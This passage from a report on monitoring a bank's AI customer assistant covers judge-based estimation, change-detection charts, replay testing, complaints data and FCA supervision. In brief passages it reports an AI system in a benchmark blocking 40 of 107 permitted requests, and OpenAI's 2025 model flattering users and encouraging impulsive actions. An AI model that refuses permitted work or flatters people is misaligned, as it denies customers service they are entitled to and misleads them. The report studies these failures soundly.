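estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled conversations − judge's rate in the sample)

The formula is ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ is 1 and does not use the judge's output when λ is 0. The best value for the bank is about 0.18, close to the share of flags that are real, and the estimate becomes 0.49%.

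*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. If the bank's true violation rate is 0.5%, people label 3,000 random conversations, and the judge has 90% sensitivity, the paper's formulas give the following 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

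| Method | Judge with 98% specificity | Judge with 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.58 | ±0.16 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.52 | ±0.15 |
| PPI++ | ±0.23 | ±0.14 |

With the less specific judge, both Rogan-Gladen and ordinary prediction-powered inference give less precise estimates than ignoring the judge, because its false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. PPI++ helps only slightly. With the more specific judge, all three methods reduce the margin of error considerably.

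The bank would do better to use the less specific judge to choose which conversations people read. Reading 900 of the 2,440 flagged conversations and 2,100 of the others, then weighting the results, would cut the margin to about ±0.11 points. This figure is optimistic, since reviewers would expect to find only one violation among the 2,100 and might well find none. The gain is still large enough that the bank should probably try this before a more elaborate correction.

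*PRECISE* (2026) and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapt prediction-powered methods to AI judges that assess rankings. The bank's problem is harder in one respect, because its random samples contain few violations.

### Charts that detect a change

The bank also has to notice when the violation rate changes, and hand-labelled samples are slow to show this. With 3,000 random conversations a month, the bank could reliably detect only roughly a doubling of the rate from one month to the next. The judge reviews every conversation, and the share it flags is available daily, so that share can give an earlier warning, although it measures violations less directly.

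A control chart plots a figure over time between limits it would seldom cross by chance, usually three standard deviations above and below its normal value. The bank has about 3,300 conversations a day, so its limits for the flagged share would be about 1.6% and 3.2%. If the violation rate doubled to 1%, the flagged share would average 2.88%, which is still within the limits, so the chart would signal on only about one day in ten.

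A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small changes that persist. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) attributes the method to a 1954 paper by Page and gives the formula, which in words is:

new total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + today's figure − normal figure − allowance)

The allowance stops small, random rises from accumulating, and is often set to half the change that the firm wants to detect. Here the normal figure is 2.44% and the allowance is 0.22 percentage points, so the total grows on days when the judge flags more than 2.66%. The bank sets the alarm at a total of 1 percentage point.

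| Day | Flagged share | Difference from 2.66% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | +0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.7% | +0.04 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3.1% | +0.44 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.8% | +0.14 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 3.0% | +0.34 | 1.20 |

The alarm goes off on the fifth day, although no single day would have crossed the control chart's upper limit. With these settings, the bank would detect a doubling in about five days on average and get a false alarm roughly once in six years. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

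Those averages assume that each day's figure is independent of the previous day's, which is unlikely in a bank. Questions about missed payments cluster around payday, and a news story can affect a whole week's conversations. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing instead for a change in what is normal given the recent past. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that changes in subject matter and inconsistent decisions on borderline posts often caused more daily variation than sampling did. They average their figures over seven days and check their alert thresholds against past data. The bank could run its chart on last year's figures and count the false alarms.

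Thresholds that suit one model may also fail on another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers developed CUSUM settings on conversations with GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The chart detected a deliberate change in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16 respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without a change. After replacing its assistant's model, the bank should therefore compare the new figures with the old ones and then set a new baseline. Without that comparison, it might accept a higher violation rate as normal.

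Human labels can make such alarms more reliable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with many from a second model to monitor a small question-answering model. When the researchers began adding questions the small model couldn't answer, this method shortened the average time to an alarm. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates.

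### Finding out what changed

A rise in the flagged share may come from a change in the assistant, the customers or the judge. Suppose the judge's supplier updates the model and specificity falls from 98% to 97.5%, while the assistant behaves exactly as before. The flagged share rises from 2.44% to 2.94%, slightly more than it would if the assistant's violation rate had doubled.

The bank can test whether the judge has changed by keeping several thousand old transcripts with settled human verdicts and running the current judge on them every week. Because the transcripts stay the same, any change in the results must come from the judge or the software around it. Detecting small changes in specificity requires a large set, most of which should be conversations without violations. When Pinterest gets an alert, Dobi and colleagues have their judge relabel the same posts and send those that most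 influence the estimate to experts. They treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have done this, because labelling errors tend to push the measured rate up when violations are rare.

A judge can also become less accurate when the assistant changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 as a judge of Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.18 as a judge of Gemma 3's. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. If the bank replaces its assistant's model, it therefore needs human labels for the new assistant's conversations before it can compare the old and new violation rates.

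A change in the mix of customers can raise the overall violation rate. In the sampling example, the rate was 3% in higher-risk conversations and 0.22% in the others. If a large employer closes and the higher-risk share grows from 10% to 15%, the overall rate rises from 0.50% to 0.64% even if both groups' rates stay the same. The bank can detect this by tracking each group separately and calculating what the overall rate would have been with last month's mix. The extra violations still affect customers, but the bank would look for the remedy in how the assistant handles financial difficulty rather than in last week's software update.

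Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased when the violation rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. Prediction-powered inference can become biased if the bank reuses labels from before the change, so this method needs labels from the current month. But new customers may bring conversations that are harder to judge, which would make old estimates of sensitivity and specificity wrong. The bank can guard against both problems by having people label a small random sample of each month's conversations.

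If the judge gives the same verdicts on the old transcripts and the customer groups are stable, the assistant is probably the cause of a change in the violation rate. The bank can test this directly by giving the old and new versions of the assistant the same conversations.

### Replaying fixed conversations

A replay test runs the old and new versions of the assistant on a fixed set of past conversations, including known failures, and grades both with the same checks. The bank should run it before its own updates and also on a schedule, in case a supplier has changed the model.

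The most useful result is how many conversations changed in each direction. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 500 conversations and the new one fails 22. If the new version fixed four of the old failures and introduced 16 new ones, 20 results changed. If the update had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to four would occur only about 1% of the time. The bank should also run the old version twice, since some results will change by chance.

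Replaying a whole conversation is difficult because if the new version asks a different question in its first reply, the customer's recorded second message may no longer make sense. The bank can avoid this by supplying the recorded conversation up to a chosen point and grading only the next reply. To test a whole conversation, it needs a simulated customer, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

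Account actions raise a similar problem. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the assistant calls the real tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives stored responses. A live rerun may produce a different answer simply because the customer's balance has changed. In a controlled replay, the assistant may make a request that has no stored response, so the bank has to decide in advance how its software will handle this. The bank also has to reset the simulated accounts between runs.

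If the new version does worse, the bank can change one component at a time to find the cause. Payzun and colleagues recommend comparing controlled variants of the model, search, prompt and tools. For example, if the failures disappear when the bank restores the old search index but keeps the new model, the new index probably caused them.

The number of repeats also affects the result. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43%. A bank that runs the old version three times and the new one eight times could mistake this difference for a loss of consistency.

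### The output-drift study

Some firms want an assistant to give the same output every time it receives the same input, partly so that an auditor can reproduce a decision months later. In *LLM Output Drift* (November 2025), Khatchadourian and Franco tested how often five models did this on three financial tasks. The tasks were answering questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase using retrieved passages, writing client messages in a fixed format with a required disclaimer, and turning questions into database queries. The study covered 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and randomness setting.

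The table shows the share of identical outputs with randomness switched off. The last column shows the result for questions about reports when a little randomness is allowed (a temperature of 0.2).

| Model | Questions about reports | Client messages | Database queries | Questions, some randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
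| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit all regulated tasks and that the largest model they tested is unsuitable whatever its settings. The evidence for this is weak. By the study's own confidence interval, 16 identical outputs out of 16 are compatible with a true consistency as low as about 81%. Five models are also too few to show that size was the cause, since the models differed in design and training. The study cites work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which traced much of the variation between repeated outputs to how servers group requests and removed it through engineering.

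The measure also counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched, so a reply offering "a payment pause" and one offering "to pause your payments" would count as drift. Such differences in wording may matter to an auditor reproducing a report, but what matters to the bank's customers is whether both replies mention the support options.

Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured "repeatability, not correctness". An assistant that quotes last year's late fee in all 16 runs is perfectly consistent, but its violation rate on that question is 100%. Repeating one question also does not test how the assistant responds when customers word it differently.

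*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows that a bank choosing the more consistent of two AI systems could pick the one that follows written rules less often. Two systems decided whether to allow, block or review proposed bank actions in 108 invented situations, three times each. The first repeated its verdicts 98.7% of the time on average, compared with 93.1% for the second. But the first followed the written rules in only 54.5% of its decisions, compared with 82.6% for the second, and gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 46 situations, compared with nine. The first system never approved a forbidden action, but it blocked 40 of 107 permitted requests and approved 36 of 108 that lacked the necessary evidence.

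A model can also reach the same decision by different steps. In another part of *DFAH-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases three times. Their decisions agreed between runs about 95% and 94% of the time, respectively, but the full sequence of lookups, including the details entered and the results, agreed only 52% and 45% of the time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 reached the same decision in all three runs, although two runs found a record of earlier fixes covering 50 similar cases and the third searched under a slightly different term and found none. Some of the differences were harmless changes of wording, so a reviewer would have to look at the case to tell whether a difference mattered.

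Even identical lookups are reassuring only if the record is complete. Khatchadourian deleted the first recorded lookup from each of 48 runs, and the records still agreed perfectly because they all lacked the same step. Comparing them with a separate log kept by the software that carried out the lookups revealed every deletion.

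## What complaints and customer outcomes reveal

An assistant can pass every check the bank has written and still leave a customer worse off. Suppose the customer who lost their job asks what happens if they miss a payment. The assistant states the correct late fee, mentions the payment pause and reduced payments, and offers a hand-off. The customer writes, "The pause sounds good, thanks", and closes the chat, believing the pause is in place. But the bank gives a pause only to customers who apply at least two working days before the payment is due, and the assistant didn't mention this. The payment fails, and the customer is charged a late fee and gets a mark on their credit file.

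The conversation passes the wording check because the customer learned that both options exist. The assistant changed nothing on the account, so no rule on account actions applied. The bank can discover the harm only from what happened afterwards.

### Later signals and the customers they miss

| Signal | When it appears | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned request | The same day | Customers who never started one because they didn't know they could |
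| Repeat contact about the same problem | Days to weeks | Customers who gave up, or who believed a wrong answer |
| Decision that staff later reverse | Days to weeks | Customers whose case no member of staff sees |
| Missed payment | The next due date, up to a month away | Customers who paid on time by borrowing elsewhere at a high rate |
| Complaint | Weeks to years | Customers who don't know about the error, blame themselves or lack the energy to complain |
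| Ombudsman finding | Usually months after the complaint | Customers who accept the bank's answer |

None of these signals proves that the assistant was at fault. A customer may leave a chat because they have their answer, and many people who miss a payment after losing a job do so because they don't have the money.

The most serious gap is that customers don't complain if they never learn that the assistant misinformed them. For example, a bank's assistant might tell 400 customers that a missed payment never affects a credit record. Of these, 340 pay on time anyway and 60 miss a payment. Fifteen of the 60 find out when another lender turns them down, five of those complain, and one goes to the ombudsman. The bank can't work out from five complaints that 400 customers heard the false statement or that 60 may have lost something. If the assistant fails to mention a payment pause, a customer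 who has never heard of one is even less likely to complain, because there is no wrong answer to dispute.

People may also fail to notice errors they could have found. *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian industry body AFIA, describes an experiment the FCA ran in 2025 on AI credit decisions. Participants struggled to detect errors, and a plain list of the data the AI had used made incorrect data harder to spot. A Financial Ombudsman Service decision describes an HSBC customer who received wrong information about an account-switching offer. The bank corrected it in its reply to his complaint, but another customer given the same information who didn't complain might never have learned it was wrong.

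Ombudsman findings take the longest. UK rules give a firm eight weeks to answer most complaints, and between April and June the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) closed 51% of cases within three months of starting to investigate. A case that took the full eight weeks and then three months would produce a finding about five months after the complaint, not counting any wait for an investigator. The bank's assistant would have handled another 500,000 conversations in those five months.

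Each finding also concerns only one customer. When a Barclays customer said others might be getting incorrect information too, the Financial Ombudsman Service replied that it was not its role in that decision to comment. In another case, the ombudsman accepted that a Santander customer had been frustrated but rejected his complaint because it didn't consider the bank solely responsible. A bank that studied only upheld complaints would miss this case. One of the 40 firms in the FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024) also examined rejected ombudsman cases to understand what had led customers to complain.

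Complaint totals can change for reasons unrelated to how firms treat customers. The ombudsman received 21% fewer cases in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, but the number of hire purchase cases, which had included many about car finance commission, fell by more than the total did, so all other cases combined rose. Professional representatives now pay £250 a case after their first ten in a year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules*, so they have less reason to submit weak ones.

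AI may raise the number of complaints by making them easier to write. Harris (2026), the ombudsman's chief operating officer, reports in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI appeared to have written or heavily assisted up to a third of a small sample of customers' responses to the ombudsman's initial assessments. Harris also reports that the number of complaints about firms' use of AI remains low. This is weak evidence that assistants cause little harm, since some customers may not realise that an AI answered them, and a bank that sorts complaints by subject may file a complaint about an assistant's wrong answer on a late fee under "fees".

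Staff sometimes fix a problem without recording a complaint, particularly at smaller firms. The FCA suggests that these firms listen to a sample of calls or review a few completed customer journeys. The bank could also phone a random sample of customers a week after they used the assistant and ask what they thought would happen next. Several would probably mention a pause they didn't have. Outsiders can look for such misunderstandings through mystery shopping. The Lending Standards Board's *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025) draws on 190 mystery-shopping webchat journeys at ten banks and lenders.

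### The FCA's review of outcomes monitoring

On 27 July 2026 the FCA published its findings on how firms use such signals. It examined board reports and other information from firms of various sizes in several sectors, and surveyed 56 firms. The findings describe what "one firm" or "some firms" did, so they don't show how common each practice is.

The FCA praised a firm that had defined a good outcome for each main product at each stage, such as joining, using the service and leaving. For the bank's loan, a good outcome might be that a customer who reports losing their income knows the options, applies for the one they want and gets a decision before the next payment is due. The bank would then count how many customers who showed interest in a pause went on to apply, and would notice the missing applications before any complaint arrived.

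Another firm reviewed the applicants it had rejected and found that some of its marketing channels were sending many people without enough income or savings for a high-risk product. It then ended two paid partnerships. Complaints from existing customers would probably not have revealed this problem.

The FCA criticised some firms for using activity figures, such as conversion rates or the number of reviews completed, as substitutes for outcomes. A similar figure for firms with assistants is the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a human stepping in. By that measure, the customer who wrongly believed they had a payment pause would count as a success. Some firms also relied on indicators that move only after harm has occurred, and many boards appeared to approve reports without challenging them.

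### Whether faster replies mean better outcomes

In one of the review's good examples, a firm learned from customer feedback and operational data that people wanted a more direct way to raise queries without making a formal complaint. It added a chat function to its app so that they could speak to someone, then used an AI chatbot to send each customer to the right team. The chatbot also searched for keywords that might indicate vulnerability and passed those cases on for priority handling. Over six months, the average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours.

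Speed can itself be an outcome, since a customer who asks for a payment pause three days before the due date may miss the deadline if the answer takes four days. But neither average shows whether the answers were right, whether customers had to come back, or how many vulnerable customers the keywords missed.

A new channel that is easy to use can also attract simple queries. If a firm has 1,000 difficult queries that each take 96 hours, and the chat brings in another 9,000 that take almost no time, the average falls to 9.6 hours even though nobody with a difficult query gets help any sooner. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole improvement at the firm in the FCA's example, because that would require about 31 instant queries for every query that still takes as long as before. The firm could find out by comparing how long similar queries took before and after it introduced the chat.

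In a less successful case from the FCA's review, a firm found unclear live chats, repeat contacts and problems that staff often failed to solve the first time. It trained staff, set clearer expectations and improved how it escalated cases, but later evidence showed that it was still passing customers between agents and not always resolving complex issues first time. The FCA considered the evidence stronger where firms had tested whether their changes reduced repeat contact and unresolved cases.

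### The FCA's chatbot experiment

In *Money Talks* (May 2025), FCA researchers Ahmed, Almond and colleagues tested whether a chatbot helps people make better choices, using an online experiment with 9,305 UK adults. Each participant played a saver who already had emergency savings, could put away £200 a month, didn't need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate without investing. Participants had to choose between an easy access account, a fixed-term account, a cash ISA (a tax-free savings account) and a regular saver, which was the right answer.

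The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three forms of guidance. The first group saw a page of questions and answers written by people. The second saw the same page and could also open a chatbot, and the third had only the chatbot. A language model had written the chatbot's text in advance, and the researchers had reviewed it for accuracy. Participants could choose from three follow-up questions but couldn't type their own.

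In the first two rows of this table, the percentages for the two chatbot groups combine the page-only group's results with the estimated effects.

| | Page only | Page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Correct answers about the savings guidance | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Opened the chatbot | n/a | 58% | 74% |
| Follow-up questions used by those who opened it | n/a | 25% | 20% |

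Adding the chatbot to the page made no clear difference. Replacing the page with the chatbot lowered the share of right choices by 12 percentage points, although participants' understanding of the accounts hardly changed. A bank that tested its assistant only with a comprehension quiz would have missed almost all of this effect.

The 12-point drop is a causal effect because guidance was randomly assigned. It is the effect of offering this chatbot instead of the page, and several things may have contributed to it. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot, so they saw no guidance. The chatbot also used different wording and presented its text in larger blocks. The combined effect matters to a bank considering replacing its help pages with an assistant, since its customers could ignore the assistant too.

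The experiment doesn't establish that using the chatbot made people choose badly, because participants decided for themselves whether to open it and how much to read. Those who opened it or read more may have been more interested in savings than the others, or more confused.

Low use probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Among people in the chatbot-only group who used at least one follow-up question, 40% chose correctly, compared with 49% of everyone in the page-only group. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If those who never opened the chatbot guessed at random among four accounts, 25% of them would have been right, so about 41% of those who opened it must have been right to produce the group's overall 37%. To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the wording and layout independently and make sure everyone read the guidance.

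Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a live chatbot might have produced different results. A current assistant could ask about the customer's circumstances and explain why one account suited them. The participants also risked none of their own money, and all used desktop or laptop computers. In an earlier FCA trial, a simple automated advice tool significantly improved borrowers' repayment decisions, so the tool's design seems to matter a lot. By contrast, ProMarket reports that people in a shopping experiment who relied on conversational AI for advice tended to spend more without getting better products.

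### Why average satisfaction can hide harm

Participants who had seen the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, even though the chatbot-only group chose worse accounts. Customers can judge whether an assistant was quick and polite, but often not whether it led them to the right product.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an updated model did well in most of the company's behaviour tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes that including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down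 ratings in the model's training probably made the problem worse.

An average can also improve while a small group's experience gets worse. If 95% of customers give the bank's assistant 4.6 out of 5 and the 5% in financial difficulty give it 2.0, the average is 4.47. If the first group's score then rises to 4.7 and the second's falls to 1.0, the average rises to about 4.52. The average also leaves out customers who gave up before the survey appeared.

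### Comparing groups of customers

The Consumer Duty requires the bank to compare groups of customers, so the bank has to know who belongs to each group. Banks usually record vulnerability with a flag on the customer's account, which staff add when the customer tells them about an illness, a death or money trouble. An assistant may also add flags, in which case its mistakes distort the comparison.

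In the next example, 10,000 customers ask for help with payments, and 2,000 of them are vulnerable. The assistant recognises half of the vulnerable customers and flags their accounts.

| Customers | Number | Got a payment pause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, with a flag | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Vulnerable, without a flag | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Not vulnerable | 8,000 | 4,800 | 60% |

Only 45% of all vulnerable customers, whether or not they had a flag, got a pause, compared with 60% of other customers. The bank's report would not show this gap. It would compare customers with a flag, 60% of whom got a pause, with customers without one, 57% of whom did, so vulnerable customers would seem to be doing slightly better than the rest. The bank can find the error by having people read a random sample of conversations with customers who have no flag.

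Broad categories also hide differences. The FCA describes a firm that reported on all its vulnerable customers together instead of separating those with health problems, little financial resilience or a recent life event such as a bereavement. The firm said the numbers were too low to divide further. It could combine several months of data, but it would then notice changes later.

A flag helps the customer only if the bank acts on it. Forvis Mazars' *Consumer Duty*, an accounting firm's summary of another FCA review, reports that some firms focused on flags and referrals but provided little evidence of adapting their products or services afterwards. The bank should record both the flag and the help each customer received.

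Comparisons between the assistant and the phone line need care because customers choose which to use. Someone in serious trouble may be more likely to phone, which would make the phone line's outcomes look worse even if its staff gave better help. When the bank has a new version of the assistant, it can avoid this problem by giving that version to a random half of customers and comparing their missed payments with the other half's. If the true rates of missed payments were 10% and 12%, the bank would need about 3,800 customers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

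### Tracing complaints to a prompt change

In this worked example, the bank normally receives about three complaints a month from customers who say they were charged a late fee despite having a payment pause. In April it receives 14. The complaints team records them under "fees" and refunds some of the charges.

An investigator matches the complaints to the assistant's logs and finds that 11 of the 14 customers had used it, all since 2 March. An engineer had added an instruction to the system prompt that day to keep replies under 80 words. The timing is only weak evidence that this change caused the complaints, because most people who complain in April would have had a recent conversation anyway, and because the bank had also rewritten its help pages on 9 March.

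The investigator reads the 11 conversations. Each reply named both support options and so passed the wording check, but none gave the deadline for applying. Reviewers then read 300 random conversations about payment difficulty from February and 300 from after the changes. The deadline is missing from 4% of the first sample and 32% of the second.

To separate the two changes, the bank replays the same 500 customer messages with each combination of prompt and help pages.

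| | Old help pages | New help pages |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 21 replies without the deadline | 24 |
| New prompt | 155 | 162 |

The new line in the prompt caused nearly all of the increase. The assistant had shortened its replies by leaving out the deadline.

Real complaints can be harder to trace to a cause. In March 2026 users began reporting that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes that affected different users at different times, so together they resembled a broad and inconsistent fall in quality. At first the company had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its tests didn't reproduce the faults. One cause was a prompt instruction to limit the length of replies, which had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic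 later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and found a 3% drop on one test.

A firm can find a software fault without learning why it reached customers. The FCA's *Understanding complaints root cause analysis* gives the example of an invented lender whose customers receive letters wrongly saying they have missed payments. The immediate cause is a faulty software update, but the root cause is poor testing and the lack of a senior manager responsible for the update. The lender then finds a similar fault in an update planned for its mortgage system and fixes it before release.

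At the bank, the investigator keeps asking why, a method the FCA has praised. The engineer's edit didn't trigger a replay test because the bank required one only for changes to policy text. The head of lending policy never saw the edit because the bank treated reply length as a matter of style. The bank decides to run the test after every prompt change and adds a check on whether the assistant explains how to apply and by when. It also searches the prompts of its other assistants for similar limits.

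The bank removes the line on 20 April, seven weeks after adding it. In that time, about 3,200 customers had asked about payment difficulty, so roughly 1,000 of them probably didn't learn the deadline. An AI judge applies the new check to all 3,200 conversations, and staff confirm the ones it flags. The loan records show that 140 of the affected customers missed a payment without applying for a pause, compared with the 11 who complained. Some of the 140 would have missed the payment anyway, so staff have to examine each account before the bank decides on redress.

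Complaints continue to arrive in May because some customers don't notice the fee or the mark on their credit file until then. The bank sorts complaints by the date of the conversation, because counting them by the month they arrived might lead it to conclude that the correction had failed. It finds few complaints about conversations after 20 April. It can't yet be sure that the correction worked, since some customers who used the assistant after that date have not reached their next payment.

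## How supervisors and outsiders detect failures

The bank traced the missing deadline because an investigator followed up 14 complaints. Otherwise, the assistant might have kept leaving the deadline out for months, until somebody outside the bank noticed. A supervisor such as the FCA can learn of a failure like this in several ways.

| Route | What the supervisor sees | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
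| Firm's own report | Failures the firm has found and considers serious | Failures its checks missed |
| Information request | The firm's answers to set questions | Whether its controls work as described |
| Review across many firms | How practice differs between firms | Individual conversations, if the evidence is mostly surveys and documents |
| Examination of one firm | Logs, transcripts and interviews with staff | Anything the firm didn't log, and the same fault at other firms |
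| Complaints data | Rises in complaints about a product or problem | Customers who didn't complain, and whether an assistant was involved |
| Whistleblower | What staff knew and the firm didn't report | Faults that no member of staff has noticed |
| Mystery shopping | What the assistant tells a test customer | Rare failures, and effects on real accounts |
| Supervised trial | An assistant in live use, and how the firm monitors it | Firms that didn't volunteer |

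### What each route would have caught

A UK firm must tell the FCA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, and must immediately report matters that could seriously harm customers. In March the bank didn't know about the missing deadline, so it had nothing to report. By late April it knew that 140 affected customers had missed a payment, which it should probably have reported. Firms that look hardest for failures tend to report the most, so a supervisor can't assume that a firm with few reports has an assistant that works well.

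Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in October that major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). If the bank had caught the 80-word limit in a replay test before release, that would have been a near miss, and reporting it could have warned other banks that were about to shorten their assistants' replies.

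Supervisors can send information requests to firms that have reported nothing. The FCA asks firms how they test models and monitor outcomes, and how they ensure fair treatment of vulnerable customers. The bank could have truthfully answered that it checked whether conversations about payment difficulty mentioned both support options, even though a third of those conversations omitted the deadline. The FCA would learn more by asking how many known violations each check caught when the bank last tested it.

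Reviews across many firms often rely on information from the firms themselves. FIN.'s *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome* describes one based on a survey of 38 firms, and the July 2026 outcomes review surveyed 56. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) describes another, on AI models with cyber capabilities, that summarises what firms reported. Comparing firms can expose a weak practice that looks normal within a single firm. But if every bank checks for the support options and none checks for the deadline, the comparison won't reveal the gap.

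RegTech Analyst's *How the FCA’s 2026 rules affect AI and communications* reports that the FCA planned to evaluate AI in insurance underwriting, claims and consumer services. The review would show more about customers' experience if it included finished conversations as well as firms' descriptions of their controls.

Examiners can read the conversations, but they have to choose the right ones. Over the seven weeks, the bank's assistant handled about 160,000 conversations, of which 3,200 concerned payment difficulty. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of those, and perhaps two would lack the deadline. If the examiners instead drew all 300 from conversations about payment difficulty, they would find nearly 100 that lacked the deadline. They would also have to know that the deadline mattered, because every one of these replies would pass under the bank's own scorecard.

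Complaints data would have shown very little. UK firms send the FCA complaint totals sorted by product and type of problem, and 11 extra complaints about late fees would not stand out among a large bank's other complaints. The data also exclude general-purpose chatbots, which the FCA does not regulate. In an April 2026 survey of 5,026 consumers reported by EconoTimes, only 40% knew they would have no formal recourse over investment advice from these chatbots.

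A whistleblower can reveal what a firm has left out of its answers. For example, an engineer might report that a manager removed a check because it made the violation rate look bad. UK banks must have internal channels for such concerns, and staff can also go straight to the regulator. Whistleblowing depends on someone who understands the fault and is willing to risk their career, so it is better at exposing concealment than an omission nobody at the bank has noticed.

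### The report of failings at more than 200 firms

Law360 reported a warning from lawyers that the FCA had detected AI failings at more than 200 firms, but this remains unconfirmed. The FCA presents its October paper as a set of examples, not a count of firms in breach. The nearest published figure is the 196 firms that took part in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, but that figure does not measure how many had failings.

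Even a confirmed figure would be hard to interpret without the number of firms examined. Failings at 200 of 210 firms would suggest an industry-wide problem, while failings at 200 of several thousand would suggest a much less common one. The FCA would also need to distinguish firms whose assistants had misled customers from firms with incomplete lists of their AI systems. Until it publishes those details, the figure can't be used to estimate how often assistants fail.

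### Australian and American findings

For *Beware the gap* (October 2024), the review of 23 licensees mentioned earlier, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission collected information on uses of AI that were live or in development in December 2023, then met 12 of the licensees in June 2024. Policies on telling consumers about AI use were even rarer than policies on fairness or bias. The commission warned that governance could fall behind as firms adopted AI faster.

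Most of the uses involved older kinds of AI than the language models behind today's assistants. The review examined whether firms had suitable arrangements, so it can't show what happened in customers' conversations, including how often they got wrong answers.

FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, looks for failures by examining its member firms. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, has a new section on generative AI. FINRA found that firms used the technology mostly to summarise documents and extract information. It advises them to monitor and log prompts and responses, and to record which version of a model they used and when. It also warns that AI agents may act beyond what the user intended, and that the series of steps they take can be hard to audit.

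This advice is closer to the daily work of monitoring than the Australian findings are, probably because American brokers already have to supervise and keep their correspondence. The section on generative AI lists matters for firms to consider. A bank can use both publications to look for gaps in its controls, but neither gives a figure, such as a violation rate, to compare its assistant against.

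### AI Live Testing

The FCA has tried to observe AI in use through AI Live Testing, a supervised trial it launched in 2025 for firms ready to use AI in UK financial markets. The FCA's regulatory staff and Advai, a London AI-testing company, help participants evaluate and govern their systems and monitor them live.

The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) describes 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Many respondents wanted the trial to prioritize systems that deal directly with consumers or make significant decisions about them. They disagreed about whether firms could evaluate such systems adequately. Some asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or 95% was necessary, and whether an AI system had to beat the human process it replaced or only match it.

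Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep the trial separate from its supervision of the firms taking part. Separation would probably make firms more candid about their failures and more willing to bring a risky system to the trial. But it would limit what supervisors learn about those firms.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
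| Uses closest to customers | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, spending and saving decisions | Targeted support for investments, credit score insights, agentic payments |

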